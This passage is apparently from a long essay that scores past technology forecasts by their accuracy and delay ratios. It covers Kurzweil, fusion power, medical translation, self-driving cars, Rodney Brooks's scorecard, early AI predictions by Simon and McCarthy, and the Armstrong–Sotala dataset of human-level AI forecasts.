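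Heinlein's record looks weak even to a sympathetic judge. Wright (2007), in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, set out to defend him against a harsher critic and graded generously. A prediction could earn a B, the second-best grade, if it was roughly accurate and the opposite prediction would have looked absurd. Wright gave a B to Heinlein's claim that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door", partly because robot probes now visit other planets. Even so, only two of the first eight predictions on Heinlein's list earned an A or a B, and four got a D for a clear miss.

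### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil is the only futurist whose record both Karnofsky and Luu assess. In 1999 he made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong later organised volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false.

According to Karnofsky, true and weakly true verdicts were about as common as false and weakly false ones for the 2009 predictions. For the 2019 predictions, false and weakly false verdicts were almost three times as common as true and weakly true ones, and 52% of all verdicts were plainly "false". The record was much worse at twenty years than at ten, although the predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder.

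Luu thinks both results are unreliable. The 2009 assessment had only eight graders, who supplied 506 ratings for 172 predictions, or about three per prediction. Armstrong rated every prediction, one other person rated 68%, and everyone else rated fewer than half. Volunteers in both assessments could skip predictions, so the resulting percentages are shares of ratings, and predictions with more ratings counted for more.

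For 2019, Luu therefore looked at the average rating of each prediction, from 1 for true to 5 for false. Only 3 of the 105 predictions (about 3%) had an average that rounds to "true", although 12% of the votes were "true". Averages move towards the middle when graders disagree, so the share of failures was lower too, with 32 predictions (30%) averaging 4.5 or worse, compared with 52% of votes for "false". Luu's 3% is therefore too low an estimate of how many predictions came true. Both methods still show far more failures than successes.

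Kurzweil's supporters quote a much higher figure. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, claimed that 86% of 147 predictions had been accurate. The 86% consists of 115 correct predictions and 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the rate is 78%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found 4 hits among 59 gradable claims, or 7 among 62 when he included some borderline cases. A disagreement that large must come mainly from how the judges read the claims.

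The list also left out Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which Deep Blue did in 1997. It omitted failed predictions too, such as a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019.

Allowing extra time helps Kurzweil more. The title of one follow-up assessment, *Kurzweil's 2009 is our 2019*, suggests a delay of about ten years, and Luu's notes contain several examples. Luu marked telephones that translate conversations, machines that screen calls and devices that read for blind people as failures for about 2010, but he thought each existed at least in part by 2022. Other predictions were still false in 2022, including that paraplegics would generally use robotic legs and that computer cables would disappear.

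Predictions that came true late support the view that Kurzweil was often right about the direction of technology, but they are still misses for someone who needed to know the date. A prediction made in 1999 for 2009 that came true in 2019 has a delay ratio of 2, because it took 20 years instead of 10.

Kurzweil also keeps postponing some of his predictions. In 2001 he expected that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that the average person's remaining lifespan would never run out. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years in a span of 15. The repeated cancer forecasts in Japan's surveys were postponed in a similar way.

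### Scoring with language models

Arb's project, which was graded by hand, took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could do the remaining work, using a newspaper article containing predictions by Asimov. The first model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in different runs on that article. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, found between 12 and 17. Spicer then had a model score the predictions on Arb's scale of 0 to 2 and compared a typical run with Arb's spreadsheet.

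The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found in the article, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, which it had probably excluded as unrelated to technology. The other two were about space, and Spicer thinks the model had merged them with similar claims.

Seven matching scores out of ten is thin evidence, since the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's at first, and Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring them closer, so the result is not a test on fresh material. Another language model had also done the matching.

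Agreement with Arb is also a limited standard, since Arb has corrected its own grades after readers complained. A better check would have several people grade new predictions independently and see whether the model disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and newer models would probably be more consistent. A person would still have to decide whether a near miss counts and choose whose predictions to grade. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) asked readers to suggest people whose predictions could be graded.

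### What the disagreement depends on

Karnofsky and Luu agree that past futurists were far too confident and that Kurzweil's predictions were too aggressive, but they draw different lessons from the overconfidence. Karnofsky distinguishes being overconfident from being unable to say something interesting that has a fair chance of being right, and points out that hit rates of 40–50% recur, including for Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*.

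How near misses are graded explains only a small part of the gap between the two verdicts. Even when ambiguous cases count as misses, Asimov and Clarke score 35–40%, which Luu accepts is well above the scores of the futurists he graded. Excluding vague hits would lower the two novelists' scores further. The rest of the gap could come from Luu reading predictions more strictly or from real differences in accuracy between the forecasters. Luu did not regrade the novelists and Arb did not grade Kaku or Dixon, so it is unknown how much each factor contributes.

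The difficulty of a prediction matters at least as much. Caplan won all 23 of his bets by waiting for other people to make extreme claims and betting against them, and Luu points out that someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is almost certain. Some of Kurzweil's few correct predictions were equally safe, such as that there would be no global economic collapse.

Arb's difficulty ratings should correct for such easy hits, but they may not measure difficulty well. Clarke was right about 58% of his difficult predictions and only 47% of all his predictions, although harder claims should fail more often. This could be chance, since only 24 of his difficult predictions had a clear outcome. Or graders may have found it hard to judge, decades later, how surprising a claim had once been.

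Karnofsky expects today's forecasts of advanced AI to do better than the novelists' casual guesses, because forecasters now research at length, weigh counterarguments and state probabilities. Luu replies that none of this helps if the most important number in the analysis is a guess by someone who doesn't know the field. The novelists' record can't settle this disagreement, because the novelists gave no probabilities and, in Karnofsky's view, put very little effort into their predictions.

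## Measuring delay in fusion, medicine and self-driving cars

A futurist's overall hit rate can hide large differences between fields. In Japan's surveys, for example, experts did worse on transport and energy than on health. Fusion power, new medical treatments and self-driving cars have also fallen short in different ways. Researchers have repeatedly pushed back the expected date for fusion power, and most treatments that look promising never reach patients. Driverless taxis did arrive, but later than many companies had promised and with more human help.

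### How long people expected to wait for fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. According to an old joke, fusion power is always 30 years away, though the number varies. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* found one account from the 1960s that put it 50 years away and another from 1986 that put it 25 to 30 years away, so both predicted it for the 2010s.

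Takeda, Keeley and Managi tested the joke in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023). They searched the literature for phrases such as "years away" and selected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They recorded how many years away each one put fusion, using the midpoint of any range. They also distinguished a demonstration plant, which would be the first to send fusion power to the grid, from the first commercial plant.

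A straight line fitted to the data suggests that the expected wait for a demonstration plant shrank by 2.5 years per decade and the wait for a commercial plant by 4.3 years, but neither trend is statistically significant. Curves fit the data better, and they show the expected wait for a demonstration plant rising to 29.2 years in 2006 and then falling, while the wait for a commercial plant peaked at 53 years in 2001.

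The paper also gives values from the demonstration curve at ten-year intervals. Adding each wait to its year shows when people expected the plant.

| Year | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

If the joke were right, the predicted date would move back ten years every decade. It moved back 19 years in the decade before 2002, almost exactly ten years between 2002 and 2012, and not at all in the following decade. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking" and that progress is accelerating. The table supports only the weaker claim that the date has stopped moving back, and nobody can check whether the date is right until 2040.

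The data are also weaker than the curves suggest. Only one publication from before 2000, a 1989 paper, gave a figure for a demonstration plant. It said fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away". The demonstration curve is a parabola, which must rise and fall symmetrically, so its early half depends partly on what people wrote after 2006.

About a dozen of the 45 publications only repeated the joke. Takeda and colleagues counted these as forecasts, assuming that authors who repeat a number agree with it. They recorded a 50-year forecast for a 2011 book that set out to "dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away". Nearly all the jokes are in the commercial category, and the number of years in them fell from 50 (1996 to 2011) to 40 (2014 and 2015) and then to 30 (from 2018). Some of the apparent rise in confidence about commercial fusion therefore comes from the change in the joke's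 number.

A few of the publications gave dates that have now passed. A 2005 article reported 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 article said commercial fusion electricity was "probably still 10 years away", but neither was achieved by those dates.

### Did fusion only lack money?

Carlos Romero Talamás, founder of the fusion company Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that optimistic dates assume adequate and steady funding. Until recently, almost all the money came from governments. In his view it was never enough, and it rose and fell with politics. When funding was low, many researchers left for other fields, taking their practical experience with them.

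A lack of funding may explain much of the delay, but it doesn't make a forecast correct if the forecast never mentioned money. None of the quotations that Takeda and colleagues list makes its date conditional on funding. Eilif Muller similarly defended Markram's deadline for a brain model by recalling a condition that was not in the talk. A forecaster who knows that governments often cut research budgets should allow for that when choosing a date.

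Other experts told Gizmodo about technical obstacles. Arianna Gleason, of the US laboratory SLAC, said the biggest was finding materials that can survive years of extreme heat and radiation. Shutaro Takeda, lead author of the 2023 review and co-founder of a fusion company, said the biggest was getting magnets, fuel production, heat extraction and remote maintenance to work together. Money would help with both problems, but nobody knows how many years it would save.

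The next decade should be a better test of the funding argument. More than 50 private companies now work on fusion, and private investors are now the largest source of funding, at least in Western countries. In 2026, Romero Talamás predicted that within ten years a fusion system would probably produce more energy than all its equipment consumes, which is a fairly clear test.

Fusion has so far worked only in the laboratory, and no fusion plant supplies a grid yet. By May 2026 the National Ignition Facility in California had achieved *ignition* ten times, meaning the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered. But the facility's lasers fire only one to three times a day, and a power plant would need about ten shots a second, at least 288,000 times as many. The public may expect a fusion plant sooner than scientists do. When Takeda asked 4,000 people in Japan when fusion would first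 generate electricity, the most common answer, given by 27%, was within ten years.

### Medical promises and animal tests

Fusion researchers have been waiting decades for the same few milestones, but medical researchers constantly propose new treatments, so we can count how many reach patients. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) summarises a count that Ioannidis and two colleagues published in 2003. They took 101 articles from leading basic-science journals of 1979 to 1983, in which researchers clearly promised that their findings would have a major use in treating or preventing disease.

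By 2003, 27 of the 101 technologies had been tested in a published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Nineteen had at least one positive trial, five were in licensed use, and only one was in wide use. The success rate is 27%, 5% or 1%, depending on which milestone counts as success. Technologies were about ten times as likely to reach human tests if the original article had an author from industry. Companies may have helped to develop these technologies, or joined the projects that already looked most promising.

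In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) tracked therapies that had been tested in animals, rather than therapies that had been promised. They collected 122 systematic reviews covering 367 therapies, and looked up when researchers first tested each therapy in animals, in people and in a randomised trial, and whether it had been approved. The table covers the 281 therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old.

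| Field | Therapies | Tested in people | Randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles and bones | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

The overall 5% approval rate depends heavily on the mix of fields, because 59% of the therapies were for the heart and circulation. About a tenth of the others won approval. The rates for the smaller groups are very uncertain. Cancer's 20%, for example, is three therapies out of 15, so one more approval would have raised it to 27%.

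Ineichen and colleagues consider the record better than critics of animal research often claim, because half the therapies reached human studies and positive results in animals usually agreed with results in people. They think flaws in the design of both animal studies and early trials may explain the low approval rate. For example, researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are elderly and have other illnesses.

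The therapies that won approval took a median of ten years from the first animal study. This median is a poor forecast for a new drug because it leaves out the 95% of therapies that had not been approved. If about half of the approvals came within ten years, only 2–3% of all the therapies were approved in that time. This is a rough estimate from about 14 approvals, and the uncertainty range for the median starts at four years and has no upper limit.

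Neither study measures how often promises with deadlines were kept. The 101 articles were chosen because they promised a clinical use, whether or not they gave a deadline, so a treatment could count as a success even if it took 20 years, and one licensed in 2004 would count as a failure. The animal studies may have contained no promise at all, since testing a drug on rats doesn't involve predicting when doctors will prescribe it. Both figures are better used as base rates for claims about treatments at the same early stage. A drug that has already done well in a large trial should be given a higher starting probability.

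### Dated promises about driverless cars

Promises about self-driving cars are easier to score because many included a target year. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. In April 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, started offering rides to selected families around Phoenix, with an employee in the driver's seat. If those rides count, Brin was right, with a delay ratio of 0.9. But Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, which gives a ratio of 1.6.

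Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, set much shorter deadlines. Since 2016 Tesla has sold customers a "Full Self-Driving" package on the promise that their cars would eventually drive them without supervision, which has not happened. According to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026), the company's standard answer about when it would happen was "end of next year", every year for a decade. In April 2019 Musk also predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, which did not happen either.

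In October 2026 Tesla gave the second quarter of 2027 as its new date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla has also narrowed its goal. Owners would add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates. Someone judging Musk's prediction should not accept this as the car he promised, which was supposed to take its owner anywhere.

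Tesla's taxi service, Robotaxi, has made some progress but is far behind Waymo's. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the cars in Austin appeared to be operating without supervision. By October the service covered parts of six US metropolitan areas, according to Lambert, though cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried safety drivers. In September, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla at one million unsupervised miles and Waymo about 200 million miles ahead.

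Waymo has a better record of keeping its own dates. It started 2026 in five US cities and planned to reach ten by the end of the year. By 2 September it was in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Las Vegas followed two weeks later. Waymo had also planned to start commercial service in London in September, but in the middle of the month it still had no permit, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026).

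Waymo's service is now too large to be called a demonstration. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used figures from the state regulator to count about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026. But Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there from July to September, so the figures do not show that the business is profitable.

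### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was one of the best-known sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He has scored them every year since and intends to continue until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his dates were a little too optimistic overall, although many people had thought them pessimistic.

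Brooks was right that the industry's own dates were far too early. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He uses the chart to show how strong the hype was, so the predictions may not be typical. He also does not accept a taxi that relies on remote human helpers as self-driving.

Brooks's own hit rate is hard to interpret because he mostly predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Only one of the 18 entries in his self-driving table also has a latest date. A prediction without one can fail only if the technology arrives early. For example, he predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction is safe, even though Brooks himself calls it far too optimistic. Such predictions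 can show that he avoided hype, but not that he knew when things would happen.

One prediction that included a deadline did well. Brooks expected the next big thing in AI, after the methods popular in 2018, to emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts the general recognition of large language models in 2023 as a hit, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

His clearest failure was a 2018 prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He still did not count the prediction as a plain miss, because staff in a control centre help the cars when they get stuck.

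That objection has some merit. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation that staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions. But Brooks also wrote that cars were believed to need help every few miles, and the California figures suggest they need it much less often. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance from July to September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The number of interventions could be higher if staff also advise cars that have not stopped.

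Brooks has since accepted remote help in another prediction. In 2018 he said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, he allows services like Waymo's to count towards that total. If they count there, they should also count in his San Francisco prediction for 2032, which is then a miss. He expected a wait of at least 14 years and it took less than seven, so the delay ratio is at most 0.5.

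In the same post Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would have ten cities at the end of 2026 and could not grow fivefold in a year. But Waymo had already reached 15 by mid-September, three times as many as in January. If it tripled again in 2027, it would have 45. Brooks will probably be right, though by a smaller margin than he expected.

Brooks also underestimated how quickly a working technology can spread. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times by January 2026. He says he did not foresee that growth.

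### Brooks's predictions for 2026 to 2035

In March 2025 Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, added five predictions that run until January 2036:

- The successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly instead of running general programs.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and "no one else matters".
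- The hands of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking humanoid robots will be too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems.
- Researchers will find promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
- Language models will need to explain which data led to their answers, and developers will surround them with mechanisms to control what they do.

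Brooks's later predictions will be harder to score than those from 2018. He gives no probabilities and does not say how good a robot hand would have to be to no longer count as "pathetic". The prediction about Waymo and Zoox is easier to test, and Tesla is the company most likely to prove it wrong. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service. Tesla's unsupervised driving since then makes that judgement less certain, although its service is still far too small to decide the industry's future.

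### Promises and outcomes compared

For unmet milestones, the table below measures the wait up to December 2026, so their delay ratios are minimums. Where a promise gave a range of dates, the ratio uses the latest one.

A short delay can produce a high ratio if the promised time was also short. If a milestone arrives one year late, the ratio is 2 for a one-year promise but 1.05 for a 20-year promise. Musk's ratios are high partly because his deadlines were short, and they exceed fusion's even though people have waited much longer for fusion.

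| Promise | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 paper: fusion energy in 10 or 20 years | 1999–2009 | **Unmet** | At least 1.8 |
| 2005 article: a fusion demonstration plant | 2025 | **Unmet** | Over 1 |
| 2016 article: commercial fusion electricity | 2026 | **Unmet** | Over 1 |
| 101 papers, 1979–1983: a major clinical use | No common date | Five in licensed use by 2003, one of them widely used | None without a date |
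| Brin, 2012: ordinary people experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Met in 2020 if nobody may be at the wheel | 1.6 |
| Tesla, 2016: unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the "end of next year" | 2017 | **Unmet**, now due in 2027 | At least 8 |
| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | **Unmet** | At least 4 |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | 2032 or later | Arrived in 2024, with remote human help | At most 0.5 |
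| Waymo, 2025: service in ten US cities | End of 2026 | Met by September 2026 | Below 1 |

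## Scoring AI predictions made before 2016

AI researchers were setting deadlines for their predictions in the 1950s, decades before the promises about self-driving cars in the 2010s. The most famous of these early predictions come from a talk Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in 1957. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it in early 1958. It contained four predictions for the next ten years.

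### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon based the predictions on programs that already existed, as shown by the long passages of his talk reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist. By 1957 several computers had been programmed with the rudiments of chess. Simon, Newell and a colleague had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and were using it to predict how people solve such problems. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois had composed music, and "a competent judge" had told Simon it was aesthetically interesting. Simon admitted that successful programs were "still very few", but each prediction had a prototype, which by Bostrom's reasoning about technologies already in limited use should have counted in its favour.

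The first prediction was that a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the talk appeared in print, for a delay ratio of 3.9. That October, Sullivan (1997) tried to score all four predictions in a mailing list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, and pointed out that the match had not been for the official title. Crocker (1997) replied that Deep Blue would probably have failed to qualify for a title match, because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. No program of 1968 could have challenged for the title under any rules, so the prediction was a miss, even though a judge who insists on the official title could call it void if the rules exclude computers.

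Simon was also wrong about how a computer would win. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he expected programmers to extract expert players' rules of thumb and teach them to the machine. Deep Blue won through what one of its programmers called "sheer speed of calculation". Simon's prediction didn't specify a method, so this doesn't change the score, but it weakens the case that his early programs were good evidence for the date. A chess expert quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki remembered laughing at the prediction, because the program behind it had never played a tournament game and had serious weaknesses. Experts could also be too pessimistic. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, which happened 13 years later.

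### An important new theorem

The second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The usual candidate is the Robbins conjecture, about *Boolean algebra*, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, explains the problem and how a program solved it. In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. If + means "or" and n means "not", two of them state that the order and grouping of terms joined by + make no difference. The third is:

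n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace it:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra obeys Robbins's equation. The hard part was to prove that anything obeying it and the other two equations must be a Boolean algebra. Huntington and Robbins failed to find a proof, and the logician Alfred Tarski later studied the problem with his students. In the early 1980s S. Winker proved that it would be enough to show that any algebra obeying the three equations contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune's program EQP started from the assumption that no such pair existed and searched for a contradiction, which it found on 10 October 1996 after about eight days. McCune then used a second program to write out the proof in detail and a third, very simple one to check it.

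So the theorem was new and a computer completed the proof, but Robbins had discovered the statement and Winker had supplied an essential step. The theorem's importance is also doubtful. *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, from McCune's employer, Argonne National Laboratory, mentions a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones. Colton later surveyed the field in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, with Simon and Newell's wording in mind, and concluded that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. Computers had only found important conjectures and proved well-known results separately.

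A more lenient judge could choose the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977 that needed a computer to check about 1,500 cases. The theorem is more famous than Robbins's, but the two men devised the proof and used the computer only for checking. The Riemann hypothesis is clearly important and was proved with AI in November 2026, but a human stated it in 1859. The delay ratio is therefore 1.9 for the four-colour theorem, 3.8 for Robbins's and 6.8 for the Riemann hypothesis. A judge who requires the computer to discover the statement as well must reject all three.

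### Music and psychology

The third prediction was that a computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". It cannot be decided because Simon did not define how many critics had to accept the music, or what "considerable" meant. If one favourable judge were enough, the ILLIAC would have met the test before he spoke, so he must have meant something more. In 1997, Sullivan could not think of any music that fit the prediction and asked other readers for suggestions.

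The fourth prediction was that psychologists would write most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about such programs. Conversable Economist accidentally cuts the prediction off after "qualitative statements". Almost any theory can be expressed as a qualitative statement, so the shortened version could hardly fail.

The prediction failed on its full wording. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach. The centre had a computer but as late as 1969 had not used it to simulate thinking. In 1965–1966 the computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. That suggests a delay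 ratio of about 2, but the test is lenient, because a psychologist can believe that thinking is computation without writing a theory as a program.

| Prediction for 1968 | Candidate and year | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 3.9 |
| Important new theorem | Four-colour theorem, 1977 | 1.9 |
| | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 3.8 |
| | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 6.8 |
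| Music of considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date | Undecidable |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Wide acceptance of the mind as a computer, late 1970s | About 2 on a lenient test |

None of the three predictions that can be judged came true by 1968. In a 1998 email exchange, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, which counts from the 1957 talk, reports that he acknowledged being wrong about chess by a factor of four. Simon's defense, like Kurzweil's, supports the direction of the predictions but not their dates.

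Simon also made a larger claim in the talk. He said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained in 1958 that it was irresponsible to use such words about machines without defining them. Simon and Newell answered that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people. Their answer makes the claim bolder, but "visible future" sets no definite deadline for judging it.

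### Levy's bet

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, made a chess prediction that was much easier to score. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives his opponent's account. At a party during a conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion. McCarthy said that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy, and Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. McCarthy and Donald Michie, the Edinburgh professor hosting the party, each took half of the bet.

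Levy wrote that until 1977 a formal match seemed pointless because none of the programs were good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In 1978 he beat the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto and won the bet. He won a second, five-year bet by beating Cray Blitz in 1984. In 1989 he lost to the computer Deep Thought, four games to none. *The History of Computer Chess* notes that he had been unbeaten by computers for 21 years after the original bet.

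Computers therefore reached McCarthy's milestone between the 1984 match and the 1989 defeat, which gives a delay ratio of 1.6 to 2.1. The bet avoided the arguments over Simon's chess prediction because it named an opponent and a deadline, and a match could settle it. McCarthy and Michie each lost £250.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. It is often attributed to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985.

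Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how extreme the claim was. In the same passage, Simon expected humans to keep many jobs, including work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. But Simon's reason was comparative advantage, which means that even if machines were better at every job, employers would use them where their lead was greatest and leave the rest to people. The passage therefore softens his forecast about employment but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do. Machines could not do all human work in 1985, and in December 2026 they still cannot do much of the manual part. The delay ratio is at least 3.

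Another famous forecast may not be genuine. In 1970 an article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A judge should not score the quotation as Minsky's. He did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which is a miss if a generation is about 30 years.

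In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over the hardest scientific problems would arrive in 1978. By 1970 his guess for a similar machine was about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Even 2004, the end of his later range, was too early.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected them from literature published from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for *human-level AI*, a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

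Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. This required some guesswork. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but this method could place them 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of it, so they rejected the theory. The other is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. The data gave that some support:

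| Label in the paper | Predictions | 16–25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| All | 95 | 34 | 36% |

The cluster is real but smaller than the joke implies, since almost two thirds of the predictions fall outside it. Armstrong and Sotala called it weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They were more disturbed that experts and non-experts made such similar predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to forecasts of AI's arrival.

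The comparison with failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed group could include only older or shorter-term forecasts. It also had just 15 cases, too few for a detailed comparison.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. People develop good judgement on tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress through steady work, which is fairly predictable, from progress that depends on a new idea. Their example of the second kind was solving the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians seldom tried to predict when that would happen. Many forecasters calculated when computers would match some measure of the brain's power, without showing that no new ideas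 were needed.

### The spreadsheet error

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and did not apply to the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

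The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. An AI researcher who explained a forecast with a model could therefore count as a non-expert. The researcher Marcus Hutter was classed as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Five people, including Good, Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had made several predictions. Grace estimated that such double entries made up just over 10% of the data. About ten of the 95 entries looked clearly misclassified to her, so the label was not random, but it was too unreliable to use in a test of expertise.

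Armstrong then repeated the analysis with the forecasters grouped by their work. AGI researchers work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

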